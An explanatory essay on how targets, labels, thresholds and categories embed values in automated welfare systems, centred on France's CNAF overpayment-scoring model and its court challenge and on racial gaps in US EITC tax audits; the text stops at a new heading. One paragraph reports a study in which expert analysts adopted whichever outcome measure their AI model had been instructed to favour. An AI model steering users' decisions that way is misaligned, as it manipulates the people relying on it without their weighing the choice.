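# How training data, optimisation targets and accepted biases put values into automated benefits systems

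## Where value choices enter an automated benefits system

An automated benefits system is software that a public agency uses to decide who receives a benefit, whose claim an official should check, or who must pay money back. Some systems apply written rules, such as an income limit, and others use statistical models to estimate from past cases how likely a new claim is to contain an error or how much help a person is likely to need. Agencies use both kinds for housing and childcare benefits, unemployment insurance and social care, hoping to save staff time and money. Courts in the Netherlands and Australia have found some such systems unlawful.

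There is little independent evidence on how automated benefits systems behave in daily use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, reports that researchers have written a great deal about these systems but have seldom evaluated one in operation. Much of the other evidence comes from court files, official inquiries and journalists' investigations.

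"Values" here means the priorities that a system's outputs reflect, whether or not anyone intended them. If most inspections fall on single parents, the system prioritises finding their errors over finding other people's, even if nobody at the agency discussed single parents. Four earlier choices lead to such results: what the model predicts, which past cases it learns from, which errors and group differences the agency will tolerate, and how it sorts people into categories. These choices recur in documented cases from France, the United States, the Netherlands, Denmark, the United Kingdom, Austria, Australia and South Africa.

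### One claim, from form to debt

A hypothetical claimant has two part-time jobs and receives housing benefit. The agency has her application form, wage reports from her employers, her past addresses and the dates on which she reported a change of income. Each fact that the software uses is called a variable. The number of times her income changed becomes a variable because it is easy to store, but the software leaves out the reason, that one employer keeps changing her shifts, because no database records it.

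A model combines the variables into a risk score between 0 and 1, which the agency uses to rank her claim against everybody else's. The agency flags every claim that scores above a threshold it sets. If her score is 0.71, she faces a check when the threshold is 0.70 but not when it is 0.75, even though the facts of her claim are the same. An agency may well base the threshold on its staffing. If its inspectors can manage 2,000 checks a month, it flags the 2,000 highest-scoring claims.

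The flag then goes to an official, who asks for payslips and decides. How much the official adds is uncertain. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, notes that people tend to follow a computer's advice because they lack time, context or skill, or because following it shifts the responsibility. For its report *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed someone who worked on software that helps to assess social insurance applications. The interviewee said that a person formally decides, but perhaps "just presses the button", in which case the decision becomes in a sense the AI's.

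At the end of the process, the official leaves the payment unchanged, cuts it, stops it, or demands past payments back as a debt. The system needs a rule even for claimants who don't respond. Gilman (2026) recounts in *Code and Consequences* that Michigan automatically made a finding of fraud against unemployment claimants who left an online questionnaire unanswered for ten days.

It matters whether the software decides a claim or only selects it for a check. A claimant wrongly found ineligible loses the payment, while one wrongly selected faces an investigation but formally remains entitled until an official rules on the claim. That makes selection harder to challenge, and people who review files one at a time can miss its unfairness. Suppose inspectors examine one group five times as often as another and decide every case correctly. Overpaid people in the less examined group will still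 mostly keep the money.

A high risk score can also lead to help. Homelessness services in North America use risk models to decide whom to house first, so people lose out when their scores are wrongly low.

### Fixed rules and models that learn

Much of this software involves no machine learning. In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan use benefits eligibility as a standard example of rules that people wrote and a computer applies. People make value choices when they write the rule and when they translate it into code. Programmers may fill gaps in a vague policy with their own judgment, and so make policy without the authority to do so. The system also leaves out any fact that the form has no field for. The chapter retells the case of an assessor who accurately recorded that an amputee applying for a state-provided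 caregiver had no foot problems.

A model that learns needs training data, which consists of past cases, each with a recorded answer called a label. If the labels are officials' earlier decisions, the model will reproduce their habits. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, based on admission files from earlier years. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier selections had done the same.

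Labels can instead record an outcome, such as an overpayment, but this removes less human judgment than it seems to. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that many apparently objective outcomes are in fact human judgments. An overpayment is on file only because an inspector looked for it and recorded it. The agency does not know whether it overpaid people it never investigated. Statisticians call this gap selective labels, and it mattered greatly in Rotterdam.

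Automated benefits systems can do grave harm whether they follow fixed rules or learn from data, and Gilman documents a case of each. Michigan's software appears to have been a rudimentary set of rules that compared records and searched for discrepancies, while the Dutch childcare benefit system had learning elements. Even simple learning models can discriminate, including logistic regression, a long-established method that weights each variable and converts the sum into a probability. FRA worries that a narrow reading of the EU's AI Act would leave such simple systems outside the law.

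### The target

Somebody has to choose the outcome that a model predicts, which is called its target. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an article on American employment law, gives the classic account of why this choice matters. An employer who wants software to find "good" employees must define a target variable, which is the measurable quantity of interest, and class labels, which divide its possible values into categories such as good and not good. Each definition can disadvantage a group even if the data contain no biased records. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of punctuality. If immigrants are on average poorer, live further from work and so arrive late more often, an employer who defines good employees as those who are rarely late will rank immigrants lower, even where they do better work.

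The lateness case is a hypothetical example of what can happen, so it can't be used to estimate how often it does. But the argument isn't specific to employment. A benefits agency also has to replace a vague aim ("find the claims that have gone wrong") with a quantity in its records.

Suppose, for example, that a benefit has two groups of claimants. In group A, 10% of claimants make errors, which average €200. In group B, 4% make errors, which average €1,500. Suppose also that the model can tell claimants apart only by their group, and that the agency has staff for 500 checks.

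If the target is any error, A has the higher risk, 10% against 4%, and the inspectors go to A. If the target is money lost, the agency multiplies the chance of an error by its average size:

- Group A: 0.10 × €200 = €20 per person
- Group B: 0.04 × €1,500 = €60 per person

The inspectors now go to B. Five hundred checks in A would find about 50 errors worth €10,000, while 500 in B would find about 20 errors worth €30,000. The checks in B would also trouble slightly more people who had done nothing wrong, 480 compared with 450.

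Neither ranking is a mistake. An agency that wants accurate files, or wants to catch small errors before they grow into large debts, has reason to prefer the first target, while a finance ministry that wants its money back will prefer the second. If group A consists largely of people with unstable working hours, the first target puts the burden of inspection on them, even if no one is hostile to them.

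The class labels can reverse the result again. Suppose the agency predicts errors but counts only those above €500, and that most errors are close to their group's average. Almost all of group A's errors then disappear from the training data, and group B becomes the risky group, even though the agency's stated aim is still to find errors. Finding people whom the agency underpays would require a different target, because none of these versions counts them. Separating fraud from honest mistakes would require a label for intent, which the amount of an overpayment cannot provide.

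Often the outcome that matters is missing from the records, so the agency predicts something related, called a proxy target. The best-known example is using health spending in place of health need. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan caution that a target may fit the agency's goal badly, or may fit it perfectly when other people object to the goal itself. Better data will fix only the first problem.

Systems that distribute help can also rank people either by how badly off they will be or by how much the help would change their outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this choice for unemployment, where equity and efficiency may favour different formulations of the problem. The effect of help is much harder to estimate than the risk, so agencies have a practical reason to rank by risk, whatever they think of the ethics.

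Even risk is hard to estimate when some people in the records have already had help. Suppose half of 100 similar jobseekers took a training course, and a year later 20% of that half and 40% of the rest are still out of work. A model trained on all 100 will put the risk at 30%, but the risk for someone who gets no course is 40%, provided the two halves did not differ in some way that the records miss. The usual remedy is to train the model only on people who did not get help.

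In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether AI assistants address this problem when an analyst asks them to write a predictive model. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks from child welfare, healthcare and employment. When the request contained no hint, the six older models never addressed the problem in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. Success rose to 99–100% when the request spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure. None of the tasks concerned benefits. Zhang and Coston also cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts adopted the outcome measure that their assistant had been randomly instructed to favour, which suggests that a target can enter a system without anyone at the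 agency having weighed it.

Targets still have an advantage, because they have to be written down. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, argues that stating a problem formally can reveal the beliefs and goals behind a project. Ordinary policy-making often leaves these hidden. The textbook chapter cites research on American housing authorities that prioritised veterans over households burdened by high rents and rarely explained why.

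### Errors and group differences

Any threshold produces mistakes in both directions. Say a model scores 10,000 claimants, of whom 500 have in fact received too much money. That share, 5%, is the base rate. The agency flags 1,000 people:

| | Overpaid | Nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 true positives | 700 false positives |
| Not flagged | 200 false negatives | 8,800 true negatives |

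This table gives two accurate error rates that sound very different. Among the 9,500 people with nothing wrong, the agency flagged 700, so the false positive rate is about 7%. Among the 1,000 people it flagged, the same 700 had nothing wrong, so the false discovery rate is 70%. At this threshold, the agency makes seven needless checks for every three overpayments it finds. A higher threshold would spare some of the 700 but miss more overpayments. The agency can use statistics to measure this trade-off, but it has to decide for itself how many needless checks are justified to find one overpayment.

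Base rates complicate any comparison between groups. If another 10,000 people have a base rate of 2%, and the model catches the same proportion of overpayments and wrongly flags the same proportion of everyone else, the false discovery rate rises to about 86%. An agency that wants equal error rates across groups therefore has to specify which rate, as Amsterdam had to.

A model that never receives a claimant's ethnicity may still use a stand-in variable, which is not itself a protected trait but correlates closely with one. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would quit. Distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. Evolv dropped it because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst see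 no obvious way to say how strong such a correlation must be before it is worrying, or how useful a variable must be to justify its use.

An accepted disparity is a difference between groups that an agency has measured and chosen to leave in place. The agency may have good reasons for that choice, and the law may or may not allow it.

### Categories of people

Some systems sort people into classes and treat each class differently. Peru's household targeting system, SISFOH, uses administrative data to classify households by poverty, which helps determine who is eligible for social support. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises a study of SISFOH by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi, who argue that such systems can change how a government defines poverty and who deserves support, as well as speed up existing policy.

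How an agency ranks its categories can matter as much as where it draws their boundaries. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two basic designs. In one, a strict hierarchy, the agency serves everyone in the top category, then moves to the next, until the money runs out. With 100 places and categories of 80, 40 and 200 people, everyone in the top category gets a place, people in the middle category have a 50% chance, and the 200 in the bottom category get nothing. If ten more people enter the top category, the middle category's chance falls to 25%, although nobody in it has become less needy.

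The alternative is to reserve a share for each category. With shares of 40, 30 and 30 places, the chances of getting a place become 50%, 75% and 15%. Everyone now has some chance, but half of the people the agency ranks as neediest go without.

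## France's choice to predict overpayments

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) is the national agency responsible for France's family allowances, housing aid, disability benefit, minimum income (the RSA) and *prime d'activité*, which tops up low wages. Its 101 local offices pay 13.8 million households, home to almost half the population, according to its press pack *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). Since 2010, CNAF has scored these households with a statistical model to help inspectors choose whom to check.

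The model is unusually well documented. Journalists and campaigners obtained the source code of early versions, and in January 2026 CNAF published the code of a new model, which replaces one it designed in 2018 and used from late 2019. The agency dropped several sensitive variables but kept the same target, and much the same groups still rank highest.

### From random checks to a ranked list

CNAF trains the model on a random sample of 6,000 households a year, according to its manual, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). It trained the new model on 12,000 files covering October 2021 to March 2023. Inspectors checked every file, and the label records whether they found an overpayment that was large enough and lasted long enough to count. They found such an overpayment in 18% of the files.

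From these cases CNAF estimates a logistic regression. Each value that a variable can take, such as "has a child over 19", gets a coefficient, which is positive if it raises the risk and negative if it lowers it. The software adds up a household's coefficients into a raw score, z, and converts that into a risk score between 0 and 1:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The algorithm converts a raw score of 0 to 0.50 and a raw score of 2 to 0.88. The conversion flattens at both ends, so a coefficient changes the final score most for households in the middle. *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, a study of the older code by Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Le Monde, found coefficients between −0.81 and +0.89. A coefficient of 0.89 raises a score of 0.50 to 0.71, but a score of 0.95 only to 0.98.

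The 2026 version uses two models because a reform changed how people make errors. Claimants of the RSA and the in-work benefit declare their income every quarter, and since March 2025 (October 2024 in five local offices) the form has come pre-filled with figures from employers and other bodies. One model, with 17 variables, scores the months before the reform, and another, with 11, scores the months after it. CNAF averages the two scores, weighting each by its number of months. In January 2026, the previous 24 months included 14 from before the reform and 10 from after it, so a household scoring 0.60 on the older model and 0.40 on the newer one would get (14 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.40) / 24, or about 0.52. From March 2027, CNAF will use only the newer model.

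The software scores every household each month and gives inspectors a list ranked from highest score to lowest. Inspectors choose households from the list using other information as well, and for home visits they also plan an efficient route. How far down the list they get depends on staffing. Under the 2018 model, 89% of the households selected had scores of 0.6 or more.

### What counts as an overpayment

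The model's target is an overpayment that totals at least €600 and lasts at least six months. CNAF's manual confirms that €600 is the total, which it describes as an average of €100 a month. Lighthouse Reports mistakenly describes the target as an overpayment of €600 or more a month, which would total at least €3,600 over six months.

Lighthouse Reports also quotes two reasons for the target from the training manual of the 2018 model. The outcome is "neither too rare nor too frequent", and it "covers 98% of fraudulent payments". The first reason is statistical, since a model learns little from an outcome that almost never or almost always occurs. The second means that nearly all fraud meets the definition, but most of what meets the definition is evidently honest error, since only 7% of the checks that began with the model in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud.

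CNAF has been fairly open that it targets overpayments. In 2022 it told the commission on access to administrative documents that it wanted to "detect situations likely to generate a risk of overpayment", according to the English version of a court application that Amnesty International (2024) published. *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries*, an article by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, attributes the choice to profitability, because overpayments are more common than fraud and easier to establish, with no need to prove intent.

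CNAF set the six-month minimum because it did not want to bother households about short overpayments, which often disappear without an inspector's involvement.

The €600 figure has stayed the same since 2018, while benefits have risen with inflation. CNAF acknowledges that the sum is now worth less and that the model will therefore reach more people. The effect may be considerable. CNAF trained its 2018 model on random checks from 2016 and 2017, and the group-by-group figures in its *Modèle DMDE 2018*, a table of that model's variables, imply that about 11% of households then met the definition. In the later sample, 18% did. Changes to the benefits themselves, such as the 2019 reform of the in-work benefit, probably account for part of the rise.

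A fixed sum is also easier to reach for households with larger benefits. Over six months, a household on €150 a month reaches €600 only if two-thirds of what it received was wrong. For a household on €1,400 a month, an error of 7% is enough. If the errors last longer, both percentages fall but the ratio between them stays the same. CNAF says in its manual that larger benefits "mechanically" raise the chance of reaching the threshold. An agency worried about lost money can reasonably want this. But the largest benefits go mostly to people with little other income or several children, so a proportionally small error is enough to put them in the target group.

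### Overpayments rather than underpayments

CNAF set up an ethics committee in March 2025, with outside experts, claimants' associations, board members and its own staff. At the meeting of 6 October, someone asked why the model looks only for overpayments when errors go both ways. According to the minutes, CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), the answer was that claimants or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments without any such check, but only 40% of overpayments.

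The argument for predicting overpayments is quite good as far as inspectors' time is concerned. About ten of every 100 underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with sixty of every 100 overpayments, as claimants are understandably keener to correct errors that leave them short than errors in their favour. Overpayments are also more common.

But the 90% is an average and doesn't show who the other 10% are. They could well be the people least able to read a benefit statement or argue with a benefits office. The figure also doesn't account for delays. A family that gets its arrears after 20 months counts as corrected, though it may have fallen behind on the rent while waiting. Neither percentage covers people who are entitled to a benefit but never claim it. Members of the committee called that subject the essential counterpoint to detecting overpayments, and CNAF gave it part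 of the December meeting. The agency already runs separate campaigns that use its data to find people who may be missing out on benefits, notably the in-work benefit.

Checks turn up underpayments as a by-product. Across all of CNAF's checks in 2024, a quarter of the money corrected was arrears owed to claimants. Lighthouse Reports found that 17% of the roughly 700,000 checks the 2018 model had triggered by late 2023 ended with CNAF owing the household money. These households got their arrears because the model had flagged them for a possible overpayment.

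In November, a working group of the committee returned to the target and considered how the results would change if, say, only overpayments of €1,000 or more counted. According to the minutes (CNAF, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique*, 2025), CNAF could not tell. In June it had looked at descriptive statistics for other sums, found no better one and kept €600. To see whom another target would select, it would have had to build a complete new model and choose the variables again, which it considered a disproportionate amount of work.

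CNAF defends its selection of households as a consequence of its aim, but it has not measured how far the selection depends on the way it specified that aim, which is a serious gap. By the arithmetic above, a higher sum would probably increase the share of selected households with large benefits, while a target expressed as a percentage of the benefit would reduce it. Nobody has published the size of either effect.

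### What raises a household's score

CNAF publishes its coefficients as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% risk corresponds to odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, with the other variables held constant. Some of the ratios in the 2026 manual are:

| Situation of the household | Months before pre-filled forms | Months after |
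|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Total benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| RSA entitlement changed twice or more in 24 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Partner without a job | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A guardianship service manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A household with a 10% risk, a figure chosen only for illustration, has odds of 0.11. With an in-work benefit above €250 and total benefits above €1,400, its odds would rise to 0.11 × 2.7 × 1.9 = 0.57 in the months before the reform, a risk of about 36%. With the ratios for the later months, the risk would be about 46%. CNAF calls the ratios "risk multipliers" in its table for the 2018 model, which overstates their effect because they multiply the odds, and multiplying the 10% risk itself by 2.7 and 1.9 would give 51%.

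Most of these ratios reflect how benefits work more than how honest claimants are. People on the in-work benefit must declare many kinds of income every three months, and they often misunderstand which ones count. A child over 19 may take a job that ends the parents' entitlement. People under guardianship have someone to fill in their forms, and their odds are 70% lower. That last ratio suggests that help with declarations could prevent some of the overpayments the model predicts, though people under guardianship also differ from other claimants in other ways. Members of the ethics committee asked CNAF to compare a prevention campaign with targeted checks.

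Households with no income are less likely to have a large overpayment than those with low and changing wages, because they have less to declare wrongly, so risk does not simply rise with poverty. CNAF says it would check households with no income more often if it selected households at random.

A new variable concerns claimants who correct the income on their pre-filled forms. In April 2026, CNAF (2026) reported that claimants accept 96% of these forms unchanged. If a claimant lowers the figure on at least two forms, by more than €150 a month on average, the model multiplies their odds of an overpayment by 2.9 unless the specialist unit has verified the corrections. CNAF told its committee that most corrections are mistaken. But claimants who correct wages that their employer reported wrongly or late will also be rated as riskier until an official examines the correction.

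Some ratios also depend on very few cases. About 1% of the sample, or roughly 120 files, involved a recent change in self-employment status, and 46% of these met the target. The ratio of 1.8 for that group therefore comes from about 55 overpayments.

### Lone parents at the top of the list

In the random checks, 31% of lone-parent households had an overpayment that met the target, compared with 18% of all households. Lone-parent households accounted for 27% of such overpayments, which implies that they were about 16% of claimants. Yet under the 2018 model they made up 43% of the highest-scoring 5% of households and 49% of the highest-scoring 1%.

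Selective labels can't produce this pattern, because CNAF drew the training files at random rather than having inspectors seek out lone parents. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, examines whether the sample is representative. The model also stays fixed for several years and is not trained on the checks it triggers. Rotterdam's model, by contrast, was trained on past investigations.

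Even in a random sample, the labels depend partly on inspectors' judgment. Inspectors sometimes decide whether a parent counts as "lone". La Quadrature du Net (2026) describes checks on whether a claimant, usually a woman, really lives alone, in which inspectors note the number plates of cars outside the house and ask the police who owns them. If inspectors are quick to conclude that a boyfriend is a partner, lone parents will have more recorded overpayments, however CNAF drew the sample. It is not known how many of the 31% arise this way.

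Even if the labels are correct, the list exaggerates the difference between lone parents and other households. Lone parents are about twice as likely to have a large overpayment. On the same rounded figures, around 14% of them are in the top 5% of scores, against 3% of other households, which makes them four times as likely to be in that group. In the top 1% they are five times as likely. If a model selected only households with large overpayments, and chose evenly among them, 27% of its list would be lone parents.

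The extra checks on lone parents arise because checks start with the highest-scoring households. Larger benefits, changing income and older children each raise a household's score, and lone parents more often have several of these at once. Someone who has been overpaid but has few of these features ranks lower. The ethics committee remarked that fairness also concerns the people who escape checks altogether. It added that no algorithm can satisfy every standard of fairness at once, a problem Amsterdam had already faced when choosing which errors to equalise.

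Removing lone parenthood from the model did not change lone parents' share of the top 5%, which was 43% both before and after CNAF's changes, for the months before pre-filled forms. The 2018 model had included lone parenthood, with an odds ratio of 1.7 compared with couples with children, as well as non-EU nationality (1.6) and the share of low-income claimants in the area. For the new model, CNAF kept a sensitive variable only if the benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments. It dropped gender and address because they failed this test, and nationality because it was too sensitive, even though the rules do differ for foreigners. It also dropped data on behaviour, such as how often people contacted the office, and any record of earlier checks or disputes.

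La Quadrature du Net had predicted this before the new model existed. It argued that debating individual variables misses the point, because CNAF can always replace a sensitive variable with acceptable ones that select the same people, and the aim of finding overpayments determines who those people are. The 2026 figures support this for lone parents, with other variables standing in for the missing one. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a model that predicts the same target from the same kind of households will pick up the same differences through the remaining variables.

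CNAF has tried only one target, so the evidence doesn't support the group's stronger claim that no version could avoid singling out the most disadvantaged. The concentration can also change, as lone parents' share of the top 5% falls to 40% for the months after the reform. The drop is small, but it occurs in the model that takes into account fewer errors on the forms.

### More inspectors, more even checks

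The share of lone parents among the households checked also depends on how many checks CNAF carries out. The November minutes work through the effect, and the numbers of lone parents follow from them:

| Households checked | Lone parents' share | Lone parents checked |
|---|---|---|
| 138,000 (top 1%) | about 50% | about 69,000 |
| 690,000 (top 5%) | 40–43% | 276,000–297,000 |
| 13.8 million (all) | about 16% | about 2.2 million |

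When there are few inspectors, they mostly check files at the very top of the list. With more inspectors, checks extend further down to more ordinary files, and the people checked become more like the population as a whole. Staffing therefore changes how unequal the system looks, even when the model stays the same.

CNAF expects to move in this direction. Pre-filled forms make many other checks unnecessary, which frees staff for checks on households selected by the model. Since March 2026, CNAF has also planned to leave at least 24 months between these checks on the same household, up from 12 or 18, which should also lead inspectors further down the list.

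The agency says moving from the top 1% to the top 5% would make the checks less concentrated. Lone parents' share of the checks would fall by several points, but their chance of being checked would rise about fourfold, from roughly 3% to 13%. Their share would fall because other households' chance would rise faster, from about 0.6% to 3.5%.

### How much of the checking starts with the model

CNAF stresses that the model is behind fewer than 1% of its checks. Lighthouse Reports writes that it selects nearly seven in ten of the people who face an in-depth investigation. Both can be right, because they count different things in different years:

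| Model's share | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | All 31.5 million checks | 2024 |
| 6.5% | The 2.5 million checks by staff | 2024 |
| Under 5% | Checks on documents | 2024 |
| 46% | The 91,000 on-site checks | 2024 |
| Nearly 70% | In-depth investigations, over 100,000 a year | Published in 2023 |

The smallest figure is a share of all 31.5 million checks. Of these, 92% are automatic corrections after an exchange of data with another public body, such as the employment service, and many claimants may never notice one. On-site checks are far more intrusive. Lighthouse Reports describes inspectors who arrive unannounced, count toothbrushes to see how many people live in the home, question neighbours and go through bank records. The model has most influence over the most intrusive checks, and the 46% figure is a claimant's best guide to that influence.

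The number of checks started by the model also fell, from 254,158 in 2021 to 166,000 in 2024, which may help explain the drop from 70% to 46%. CNAF's figures for 2024 are not quite consistent. It says a third of the 166,000 checks took place on site, but 46% of 91,000 is about 42,000, or a quarter of the 166,000.

Inspectors also choose whom to visit in other ways. According to La Quadrature du Net, police requests lead to several thousand checks a year, and the police need only suspect that somebody is receiving benefits unlawfully. In November 2026, the group started a separate court action against the exchange of information behind these checks. CNAF defended the model by telling its ethics committee that inspectors might otherwise rely only on their own, possibly biased, criteria, which is a plausible concern.

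### The case before the Conseil d'État

In 2024 fifteen organisations, including ANAS, the national association of social workers, asked CNAF to abolish the scoring. CNAF did not reply, and under French administrative law its silence counted as a refusal from 16 September. On 15 October the organisations challenged that refusal before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, as case 498440. Ten more organisations, including trade unions and European rights groups, had joined the case by early 2026.

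The claimants allege both direct discrimination (worse treatment because of a protected trait) and indirect discrimination (a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification). French law helps them because its protected traits include family situation and particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic circumstances, so poverty can be a ground of discrimination.

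The claimants make their direct argument in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a brief of 30 January 2026. They treat every odds ratio above 1 that relates to family or poverty as worse treatment: the partner without a job, the child over 19, the RSA, high benefits. CNAF replies that it needs these facts to calculate entitlements. The claimants answer that calculating a benefit from family size harms nobody, whereas using family size to pick people for inspection does. This distinction is fair, but on this view almost any risk model for means-tested benefits would be unlawful, because nearly every fact involved in such benefits is connected with poverty. CNAF makes the same point in its own defence when it says that the only alternative is random selection.

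To show indirect discrimination, the claimants rely on CNAF's own October 2025 study of the highest-scoring 5%. They say lone parents, especially women, are overrepresented in this group, as are households with children, unemployed people, people earning up to the minimum wage and households with a non-EU national. The same groups stand out under the old and the new model, although the new one includes neither gender nor nationality. CNAF told the court that the study was not reliable or significant. This reply is weak, because CNAF's own statistics department carried out the study on all benefit claimants in 2024.

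CNAF's better defence is that the disparity serves a legitimate aim, finding overpayments and paying people correctly, and that limited staff make some targeting necessary. It has measured the concentration on lone parents and has put the new model into use, so it has accepted the disparity. It plans to monitor who gets checked, and to compare the model's results with those from a random draw and from simply selecting the largest benefits.

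The benefit of targeting is still uncertain after 15 years. Of the households that the 2018 model selected, 35% had to repay something, and the average amount across all checks was €821. In random checks from 2016 and 2017, about 15% owed money. But in the newer random sample, 18% had a large overpayment, without counting smaller ones, so the model may now find overpayments at most twice as often as random selection. In CNAF's 2025 tests, the new model found more of the targeted overpayments than the old one, and their average size was larger. The claimants maintain that other kinds of check are more effective.

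The parties also disagree about whether the inspector or the score decides who is checked. CNAF points out that an inspector chooses every case, and that under the 2018 model 37% of files with scores of 0.9 or more went unchecked for a year. The claimants cite the November minutes, according to which inspectors check almost all of the top 1%. They argue that the score is itself the decision, relying on a 2023 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice about the credit agency SCHUFA. They add that if the score hardly affects who is checked, CNAF has no need to process the data of millions of people to produce it. In any case, the inspector's discretion can spare a household near the top of the list but does little to bring in one near the bottom.

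The Défenseur des droits, France's independent ombudsman for rights and discrimination, sent the court an opinion in October 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the ombudsman confirmed serious discrimination in the algorithm, and according to the claimants' brief, it found no legitimate aim that could justify the over-representation. Both accounts come from the claimants' side of the case.

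CNAF's own working group was uneasy. According to its minutes, the agency has to prove that its models do not discriminate, and a debate about random checks will be hard to avoid. The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice, so that the answer would apply across the EU. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, but no ruling appears to have been published by early December.

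## Changing the target in US tax audits and care programmes

CNAF never built a model with a different target, so it could not tell how far its choice to target overpayments determined which households ranked highest. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes that comparison for tax audits in the United States. It uses about 148 million tax returns for 2014 to simulate whom the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, would have audited under other targets. Among people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, changing the target reversed the racial gap in audits.

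These audits are relevant to benefits because the United States runs its largest cash-based safety net programme, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), through the tax system. The EITC costs $64 billion a year and goes to about 31 million working households with low or middle incomes. If the credit is larger than the tax a household owes, the government pays out the difference. In 2014 the maximum was $496 for a claimant without children and $6,143 for one with three or more. To count, a child must be a relative of a listed kind, live with the claimant for more than half the year and generally be under 19, or under 24 if a full-time student.

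In recent years, at least 40% of audits of individual taxpayers have concerned returns that claim the EITC. The IRS conducts nearly all of these audits by post. It asks for documents and generally refuses the claim if it receives no reply by the deadline. In about two-thirds of cases it withholds the refund until the audit ends. A program called the Dependent Database selects about three-quarters of the returns, and no examiner reviews the selection. The program flags returns using rules and risk scores that draw on tax records, birth certificates and state child custody records. According to the trade publication FedScoop, a machine-learning model then scores the flagged returns.

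### Estimating race from names and addresses

The IRS does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select audits. To measure a racial gap anyway, Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from three facts: first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. Each fact multiplies the odds:

odds of being Black = odds in the population × ratio for first name × ratio for surname × ratio for area

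A ratio of 3 for a surname means the name is three times as common among Black people as among everyone else. About 12% of the US population is Black, so the odds that a person is Black are 0.12 / 0.88, or about 0.14. Multiplying these odds by hypothetical ratios of 2, 3 and 4 raises them to about 3.3, a probability of 77%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that names and areas are unconnected among people of the same race, which is probably untrue. The researchers therefore checked the estimates for about 2.5 million taxpayers against North Carolina's voter register, which includes race, and found them reasonably accurate. They also got similar results when they used the area alone.

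A probability doesn't put anyone in a group, so the researchers calculated the gap in two ways. One method counts a person with a probability of 77% as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one, then compares the two averages. The other fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises and reads off the difference between 0 and 1. Let Y be whether the IRS audited a person, B whether the person is Black, b the estimated probability and D the true gap. E stands for an average, and a covariance is positive when two things tend to rise together. The methods then give:

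- Weighted averages: D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)
- Straight line: D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The covariance in the first formula is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black people more often than others. The covariance in the second is positive if, among people of the same race, the IRS audits those with typically Black names and neighbourhoods more often, perhaps because they are poorer. Both covariances were positive in the North Carolina data, so the weighted averages understate the gap and the straight line overstates it.

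Using weighted averages, the researchers estimated that the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a ratio of 2.9. Fitting a straight line instead gave a ratio of 4.7. They found comparable gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018.

### A gap within one benefit

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits claimants at more than four times the rate of other taxpayers, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates. Between 70% and 73% of the gap comes from the difference in audit rates between Black claimants and other claimants. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. This share ranges from 32% to 83% depending on how the gap is divided up, and GAO's *Tax Enforcement*, a review by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, cites 78%. The gap was especially wide among unmarried men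 who claimed dependants, where the audit rate was more than four percentage points higher for Black men. Because the software never uses race, this is a gap in effects, which US civil rights law treats differently from unequal treatment.

Larger debts don't explain why the IRS audits Black EITC claimants more often. Each year the IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line, so it learns what people owe even when nothing on their return looked suspicious. Elzayn and colleagues studied the EITC claimants among nearly 72,000 such audits between 2010 and 2014. Black claimants tended to have underpaid by more, but the IRS audited them more often even than other claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts.

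### The same returns under different targets

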